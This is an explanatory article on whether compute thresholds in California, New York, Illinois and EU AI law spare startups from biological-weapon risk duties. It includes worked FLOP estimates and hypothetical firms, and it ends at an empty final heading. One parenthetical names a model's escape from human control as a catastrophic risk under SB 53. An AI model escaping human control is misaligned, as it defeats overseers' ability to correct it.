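# Do training-compute thresholds keep biological misuse duties off AI startups?

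## What are biological misuse duties, and why are they tied to training compute?

A biological misuse duty is a legal duty on an AI developer to assess, disclose or reduce the risk that its model helps someone create or release a biological weapon. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such duties. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and yearly independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028. Congress has several bills before it but has passed none.

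These laws require only a few AI developers to guard against biological weapons, and they identify those developers chiefly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 under the US state laws, which add a revenue test for the heaviest duties.

### The harm

In SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an archive of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things. The one that matters here is giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a biological weapon, or a chemical, radiological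 or nuclear one. (The others are cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from human control.)

New York's legislature later amended its act to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeats this definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules, finds the same family of weapons in every US bill it covers.

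Much depends on the term "expert-level", but neither act defines it. An exclusion partly clarifies the term by leaving out information that anyone can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of how a disease spreads therefore doesn't count. The target is closer to a patient tutor with a doctorate, who spots the mistakes a novice would otherwise make. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the increase in a person's success at a task when they use the model instead of other resources.

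### The duties

The laws mostly require developers to write things down and publish them. Under SB 53, the largest developers must write a safety framework, post it on their websites and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does when a model reaches that point, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy of the model. The company, not the state, chooses the danger level, but in New York a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

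To assess risk, a developer tests a model against thresholds it has set itself. The developer must describe in its framework how the results affect its decision to release the model or to use it extensively inside the company. Large developers in California also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, intended uses and languages. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A company above the compute threshold but with too little revenue to count as large could therefore meet the disclosure duty without publishing anything about biology, though it must not make materially false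 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York allows 72 hours. Both shorten the limit to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois goes further than both by requiring independent audits. California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties, but does not require the company to pass an audit.

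The EU's list is similar. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, says that a provider whose model is trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

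SB 53 deliberately emphasizes disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is an attempt to gather the evidence they lack first. The choice of which companies to cover therefore matters more than it looks, since the law gathers no such evidence from the rest.

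### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not a speed. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler illustrate this with the NVIDIA A100, an AI processor that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take roughly 1,000 of these chips a year, and 10^26 would take roughly 10,000.

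Nobody tallies operations one by one. For a language model the standard estimate needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A parameter is an adjustable number inside the model, and a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The computer first multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

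DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because its developer published the numbers. The model holds 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them, a design known as mixture of experts. DeepSeek (2024) reports 14.8 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Only the parameters active for a given token count toward the total, because the idle ones do no arithmetic. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The smaller figure is also consistent with the 2.664 million processor-hours DeepSeek reports for the main training run. Together they imply about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, a believable rate for hardware newer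 than the A100.

Laws and researchers disagree about whether training compute should include the further rounds of training that developers use to adjust a model after the main run ("pre-training"). SB 53 counts them, and a recital of the EU Act suggests doing the same. Heim and Koessler would leave them out, partly because they involve few operations (in 2024 they put fine-tuning at usually about 1 percent of pre-training compute) and partly because recounting every adjusted version would be very burdensome. For DeepSeek-V3, the choice barely changes the total, since everything after pre-training took under 5 percent of the processor-hours. But a small share of the compute can make a large difference to the model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

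The thresholds have stayed the same while the compute used to train leading models has increased. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no official report of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in an analysis of SB 53, wrote that outside analysts put only a few models above that level. By late 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

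### The case for compute

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on their largest models. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. CSIS traces the high thresholds in later US bills to that order. In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended the use of training compute to set such thresholds.

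Much of the case for compute thresholds is about timing. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins, because it has to book the chips and find the money. A duty based on compute can therefore apply even before the model exists, while tests of what a model can do have to wait until it has been trained. Compute is also fairly easy for outsiders to check, since the company that rents out the processors can confirm how much a customer used without learning the details of the model's design.

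Heim and Koessler base the link between training compute and danger on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Lower error tends to bring better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stop just short of 10^26 to escape the duties. They can, but scaling laws imply that, with a given set of methods, they will end up with a weaker model than they could have had. This argument is fairly strong for a single training run but weaker over several years, because improved methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

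Training with more compute also costs more, which is the part of the argument that concerns small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate processor costs of about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic and excluding staff and earlier experiments. DeepSeek's figures suggest a higher cost. It priced its final training at $5.576 million, also excluding prior research, which works out to about $17 million per 10^25 operations. A threshold in this range more or less automatically exempts university groups and small businesses, without anyone having to define "small". Startups are much more likely to be exempt at 10^26 than at 10^25, though, since a well-funded one can raise $17 million.

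California's legislators wanted that shield, and wrote in SB 53's findings that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also ordered a yearly review of the act's definitions. The considerations for that review closely resemble Heim and Koessler's list: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

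### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy". Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. The overall link between compute and risk can therefore be looser than any single step. If, for illustration, each of the three correlations were 0.8 and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

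They therefore want the threshold to serve only as an "initial filter". A model that crosses it would undergo testing and risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. The EU Act allows for this, since a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute.

A compute threshold can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and the second error is harder to fix. An assessment should show that the harmless model is harmless, after the developer has lost some time and money. But the law requires no assessment of a model the threshold misses, so perhaps nobody finds out that it is dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and look to other regulation to address part of the problem.

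A separate paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further, arguing that lawmakers should regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models, because criteria based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date and may be difficult to update. This approach would help startups a lot, but it would not address a dangerous model from a small company.

### Two worries

Some worry that compute thresholds will impose duties on firms too small to bear them. Sacks has raised this objection to a draft federal bill by the AI company Anthropic, which sets a compute threshold of 10^25. In an October 2026 post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The following month he added that the costs of complying could give better-funded laboratories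 an edge. Whether the duties would reach small firms depends on the bill's wording. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the policy framework behind the draft also sets minimum levels of revenue or research spending.

The other worry, which California's legislators shared, is that models too small for the law to cover will have dangerous capabilities. After their finding about sparing smaller companies, the legislators added that models from those companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

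Algorithmic efficiency is a large part of the reason. Better designs and training methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Developers can also use distillation as a shortcut, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. When a developer releases a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use.

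DeepSeek-V3 combines all three. Its developer cut the cost of training through new engineering, distilled reasoning ability from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and put the weights online. It reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time, with a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These results came from general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, which don't measure how much the model would help with a weapon.

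The two worries call for opposite changes to the threshold. Suppose methods improve until half the compute produces the same ability. A regulator can halve the threshold to keep covering that ability, which brings in developers with half the budget, or leave it alone to spare them, which exempts equally capable models. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and do not claim to resolve it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change the numbers in them.

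## Which developers do the California, New York and Illinois laws cover?

The three state laws impose their heaviest duties on companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the compute condition has a few light duties, and one that meets only the revenue condition has none.

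### California's coverage test

California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, covers a developer only if its model is a "foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. Chatbots meet this definition. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences probably doesn't, and would then fall outside the act however much compute its training took.

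A foundation model is a "frontier model" if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the main run and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. Integer and floating-point operations both count, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats. Each model is counted separately, so a company that trains ten unrelated models with 9 × 10^25 operations each has no frontier model, even though it has used nine times the threshold in total.

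A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" that much compute on it. Because intended compute counts, the duties can start when training does. A company that only rents access to someone else's frontier model hasn't trained one, so it isn't a frontier developer.

Finally, a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. A big technology company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. Revenue from any line of business counts, so advertising or cloud sales can put a developer over the threshold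 even if its AI business loses money.

The affiliate rule depends on "control", which SB 53 doesn't define, so there is some doubt about whether a laboratory counts as an affiliate of a much bigger company that holds a large minority stake in it. The rule also combines only revenue. If two sister companies each train a model just under the compute threshold, nothing in the act adds their training operations together.

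### What each group must do

All three states use the definition of catastrophic risk given earlier, whose biological part covers a frontier model's "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon. Since the definition mentions only frontier models, a smaller model can't pose a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, even if it gives the same help. Even the biggest companies, whose safety frameworks have to cover their frontier models, can release a model below the threshold without publishing any assessment of it.

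The table sets out who owes which duty. "Every" means every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and "large" means only large frontier developers.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Every | Every | Every |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every, within 15 days | Every, within 72 hours | Every, within 72 hours |
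| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Every | Every | Every |
| Let safety staff raise concerns without retaliation | Every | No such duty | Every |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Large | Large, from 2028 |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large | Large | Large |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large | Large | Large |
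| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large | No such duty | Large |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | No such duty | Large, every two years | Large, every year |
| Pay for an independent audit each year | No such duty | No such duty | Large, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large only: $1 million per violation | Large only: $1 million, then $3 million | Large only: $1 million, then $3 million |

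Almost all of the laws' biological provisions are in the "large" rows. The Carnegie Endowment noted that most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a company crosses both thresholds.

Each state's main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law in all three states but faces no fine under any of these acts. New York and Illinois also have a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. That clause applies to "any person" with a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines. But only large developers have to file the statement, so the clause presumably applies only to them.

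California's protection for employees has more force against a smaller developer. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction and, if successful, recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This part of SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, including small ones, so an employee of a frontier developer could warn the Attorney General about a dangerous model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations and still be protected. It does not protect employees of a company that has never crossed that threshold, even if the model is the same.

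Illinois copies most of these protections but limits them to risks from frontier models and creates no new right for individuals to sue.

### New York's final text

Many explanations of the RAISE Act describe its original version, which will never take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The original identified developers by the cost of the compute they used, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), and the agreed changes replaced this with the $500 million revenue test. Hochul signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's record of the bill, *New York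 S 8828* (2026). The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that omits the clause on distilled models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

New York's act is now close to California's law. The New York State Senate's text uses the same definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model, an affiliate and both kinds of developer. But the act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

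New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Large developers must tell this office who owns them and pay a proportionate share of its running costs, which smaller frontier developers do not have to pay. Each large developer pays more when the act covers fewer of them.

### Illinois and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It was the third such state law and the first to require independent annual audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statements and whistleblower rules start on January 1, 2027, and the safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

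The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks and reports. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

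In these compliance audits, the auditor mainly checks whether the company did what the act and its own framework required, and doesn't have to test whether a model could help make a weapon. A company with just over $500 million in revenue must pay for an audit, as must a company with a hundred times that revenue.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate nationwide. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* goes further, interpreting them to cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. On that reading, a startup can't avoid the laws by having its office in another state or country, and has to rely on the compute and revenue tests to stay outside them.

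### A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model

A startup that downloads the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 and trains it further on medical records would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations only if it used about 29 times as much compute as the original training. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the startup would have to add about 9.7 × 10^25 more.

The answer is less obvious if the original model was already over the threshold. Say its developer used 2 × 10^26 operations and the startup adds 2 × 10^24. The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run, so the fine-tuned version, at 2.02 × 10^26, may well be a frontier model. But the startup itself used only a fiftieth of the threshold. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute, and the natural reading is that the startup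 hasn't. On that reading, it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under either act.

Illinois left those words out. Its act covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations. Someone could argue that fine-tuning is training, that the result is a frontier model, and that the original run counts toward the total. This seems a poor reading, because it would make anyone who adjusts such a model at home a frontier developer, but the text doesn't rule it out as clearly as California's does. If the startup lost the argument, its burden would be fairly light. It would have to publish the basic report, report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit and wouldn't face fines under the act.

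The company that released the weights remains responsible for its own model. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify, so a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it puts a new frontier model online. But nobody has to assess how the startup's changes affected the model.

### A rich laboratory with little revenue

A laboratory that has raised billions from investors, has trained a model above 10^26 operations and earns $40 million a year is a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one, because investment isn't revenue. Such a company is plausible because the earlier estimates imply that the compute for a run of that size costs between $70 million and $170 million, more than this laboratory earns in a year but a small part of what it has raised.

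The laboratory has only the light duties, so it does not need a safety framework or a published assessment of biological risk. If it makes such an assessment anyway and lies about the result, it breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under these acts.

The revenue test serves its purpose worst here, because a laboratory with billions in the bank can afford to write a framework and run some tests, but it still counts as "small" because the test ignores how much it can spend. A test based on training costs would have covered it. New York's original act had one, and so did SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 1047 as covering models that took 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

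The laboratory could lose its exemption by growing. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2028, and its first Illinois audit duty follows 90 days later. A takeover could end the exemption much sooner. Once a company with enough revenue controls the laboratory, the affiliate rule also counts that company's revenue from the previous year, so the heavier duties apply even if the laboratory's own sales haven't grown.

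### A large company with a small model

The third case is a firm with $2 billion in revenue whose only model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 and 3 percent of the threshold. The firm isn't a frontier developer, so it can't be a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It has no duties under any of the three acts. California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports of incidents involving smaller models, but only from frontier developers.

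Suppose the firm then trains another model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The firm becomes a large frontier developer and must write a framework, but the framework has to cover only the new model, even if tests show that the older one would be more useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

The laws thus impose more duties on the laboratory with $40 million in revenue than on the firm with $2 billion. That is defensible if training compute is a good guide to danger. If it isn't, the firm with far more money to spend on safety avoids the extra duties for a reason that has little to do with risk.

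### The companies covered now

There doesn't seem to be an official list of covered companies yet, so any list is an estimate. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the companies that SB 315 targets. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the RAISE Act's targets. It described the older text, but the new version still covers general models above 10^26 operations from companies with large revenues, so there is no obvious reason to drop any of the five.

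There are also few models above the threshold. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted three that met California's tests, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring still refers to only a handful in 2026, but cites projections of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies should grow more slowly, because one company can release several models in a year.

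New York's office and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency must each publish the names of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and both filing duties begin in January 2027. Smaller frontier developers don't file, so the lists won't show how many companies are in the lower tier, which is the number that matters most for the question of startups.

### How $100 million became $500 million

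SB 53 covered more companies for most of its time in the legislature than the final law does. The early July 2025 version applied to every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test at its hearing on July 16, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

By September, the bill's revenue threshold for large developers was $500 million, one of many changes made to answer its opponents. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the independent audits due to begin in 2030 were dropped. The September text also created the lighter tier. Under the July amendments, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties. Compared with that version, the final law removed most duties for companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million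 but added a few for those below $100 million.

The July version required a large developer's safety protocol to cover its foundation models in general, and the developer had to explain any omissions. In a less noticed change, the final act excludes models below the compute threshold, so a company does not have to explain why it leaves out its smaller models, even though it may know better than anyone which of them deserve attention.

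### Who can recommend new definitions

The July bill also let California's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, starting by January 1, 2027 and then every year. According to the committee's analysis, this was because training might become more efficient or compute might stop being the best guide to risk. The Attorney General could have adopted a different compute threshold, or a test based on a model's capabilities or a company's finances.

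Even the stronger version of SB 53 didn't let the Attorney General use this power to cover poorly funded developers or developers well behind the frontier, a limit that matters for startups. If the Attorney General found that such developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a report to the legislature with a proposal, and covering them would have taken a new act.

In September, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition and gave the Department of Technology its current advisory role. Some guides still describe the old arrangement. The United States Studies Centre's guide, for example, includes the Attorney General's power and the old $10 million figure for fines.

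SB 53 directs the Department to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development and to keep the large tier for "well-resourced" frontier developers. The Department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Under this wording, it could recommend counting money raised as well as money earned, which would bring the rich laboratory into the large tier. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats the yearly review as a response to scope creep, the risk that more developers will cross a fixed threshold as computing advances. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the opposite concern, that a fixed threshold will miss newer, more efficient models. Keeping the definition at the frontier would mean raising the threshold, which would ease Orrick's concern but worsen the Reason Foundation's.

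New York and Illinois will take longer. New York's new office must report every year from January 1, 2028, and the Illinois agency from January 1, 2029. Both reports can recommend changes to the law. New York's office can also make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. This gives it some power to add to the duties of companies already covered, but the thresholds are set in the statute.

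If Congress adopts its own definition, California's Department must also align its recommendations with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. A lower federal threshold could therefore lead the Department to propose a lower one for California, although the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier would be a reason not to.

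## Does the EU's lower threshold reach smaller developers?

In law, the EU's lower threshold does reach smaller developers. Its biological misuse duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and apply regardless of the developer's revenue. The earlier estimates put the cost of a training run that size at $7 million to $17 million, and a startup that does one has much the same duties as Google. Many more startups can afford to cross a second, lower EU threshold of 10^23 operations, but the duties there don't concern weapons.

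The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its scope clause, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), sets no minimum company size. Uploading a model to a public repository or selling access to it online can count as placing it on the market.

### The two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and performs a wide range of tasks competently, which is hard for a company to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a compute threshold. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute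 to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the formula given earlier, such a model reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

The lower threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations just to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and neither is one that only forecasts the weather. The guidelines give no example of a biological sequence model, one trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences, but by the same reasoning most of these probably wouldn't count as general-purpose. The higher threshold then wouldn't apply to them either, because only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model.

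Above 10^23 operations, a provider must document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation and the representative. A model like DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, is in this lower tier, so its provider doesn't have to find out whether the model could help with a weapon.

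Above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as a systemic-risk model and loses the open-source exemptions. The total includes all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate private training data, even if the developer later discards that data. It excludes compute used for safety testing and failed experiments.

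The EU's compute count also leaves out the compute used to train a stronger model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation, which helps small firms a lot. Suppose a startup generates a trillion tokens of training text with a model that has 37 billion active parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the startup adds 2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 7.4 × 10^22 operations, to its total, which is under 1 percent of the threshold.

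The table compares the EU's treatment of four general-purpose models with California's.

| Training compute | Developer's revenue | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | Any | Documentation and copyright duties | None |
| 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | All systemic-risk duties | None |
| 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | All systemic-risk duties | Light duties only |
| 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | All systemic-risk duties | All duties |

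The second and third rows contain the firms that the American tests spare and the EU's does not.

### Notifying the Commission and objecting

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses 10^25 operations, or once the provider knows that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The estimate can be wrong by up to 30 percent. A startup that expects to use 9 × 10^24 operations might therefore end up at 1.17 × 10^25, and it has to keep tracking the total during training.

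With its notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or forecasts of them, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can't rely on its safeguards. A startup that has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons still has a systemic-risk model, though the refusals count toward its duty to reduce the risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the objection, so even a startup that expects to win has to start complying.

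The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A small developer's objection should therefore get stronger each year. If the leading models are now trained with around 10^27 operations, as Sacks estimates, a model just above 10^25 used about 1 percent as much compute.

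This helps startups but creates a difficulty for biosecurity, because a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon keeps that ability when another company releases a better one. Its provider could still argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, and so escape the duties. Even if the Commission accepted that argument, it could later designate the model as a systemic-risk model.

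### The biological part of the duties

Article 55 of the Act contains the duties listed earlier, from evaluating a systemic-risk model to securing it. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, describes these duties in detail. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to examine a fixed list of risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists such incidents among the large-scale harms that providers of systemic-risk models must address.

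Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must have its safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it releases the model. A startup that takes the full two weeks to notify therefore has at most six weeks to finish the framework after learning that it will cross the threshold.

For biology, the developer first works out scenarios in which someone might use the model to cause harm, then tests the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists suitable methods, including question sets, adversarial testing (in which testers try to defeat the safeguards), and studies of how much better people perform with the model's help. These studies measure uplift directly, but they need human participants and take longer than running a benchmark.

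The developer compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance. It must leave a safety margin, partly because its testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again. SB 53 doesn't require the risk to be acceptable before a developer goes ahead.

As in California, the company decides what level of risk is acceptable. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework within five business days and a report on each model before release. The office could therefore notice if a small company set its acceptable level of risk absurdly high.

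Some parts of the Code suit a big company better than a startup. The chapter encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities. According to the chapter, this takes more technical effort than a blunter method. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study interpreting the Code's staffing rules, identifies risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance as the four responsibilities a provider must assign. The provider must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and compute. Meeting these requirements could take up a noticeable share of the workforce in a company of thirty people.

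A provider can refuse to sign the Code, but must then show the AI Office that its own methods meet the Act's requirements, for example by comparing them with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information. For most small firms, signing is probably cheaper.

### Relief for small firms

A recital in the Code's chapter provides for simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply, where proportionate, and suggests that they may be exempt from some reporting commitments. These firms can also ask the AI Office for help with monitoring a model after release. The same relief extends to small mid-caps, companies somewhat too big to count as medium-sized. But a small provider still has to test its model for biological risk and reduce any risk it finds.

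The European Commission promised to give "particular consideration" to the situation of companies that had not put a systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025. It also plans to allow for the shortage of experienced outside evaluators. These statements are about how strictly it will enforce the law, so a startup can't treat them as an exemption.

In the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed extending simplified documentation and gentler penalties from small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, small mid-caps gain the privileges in Article 99 of the Act. But fines on providers of general-purpose models come under Article 101, so the gentler penalties probably don't help a startup that has trained one of these models.

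### Enforcement since August 2026

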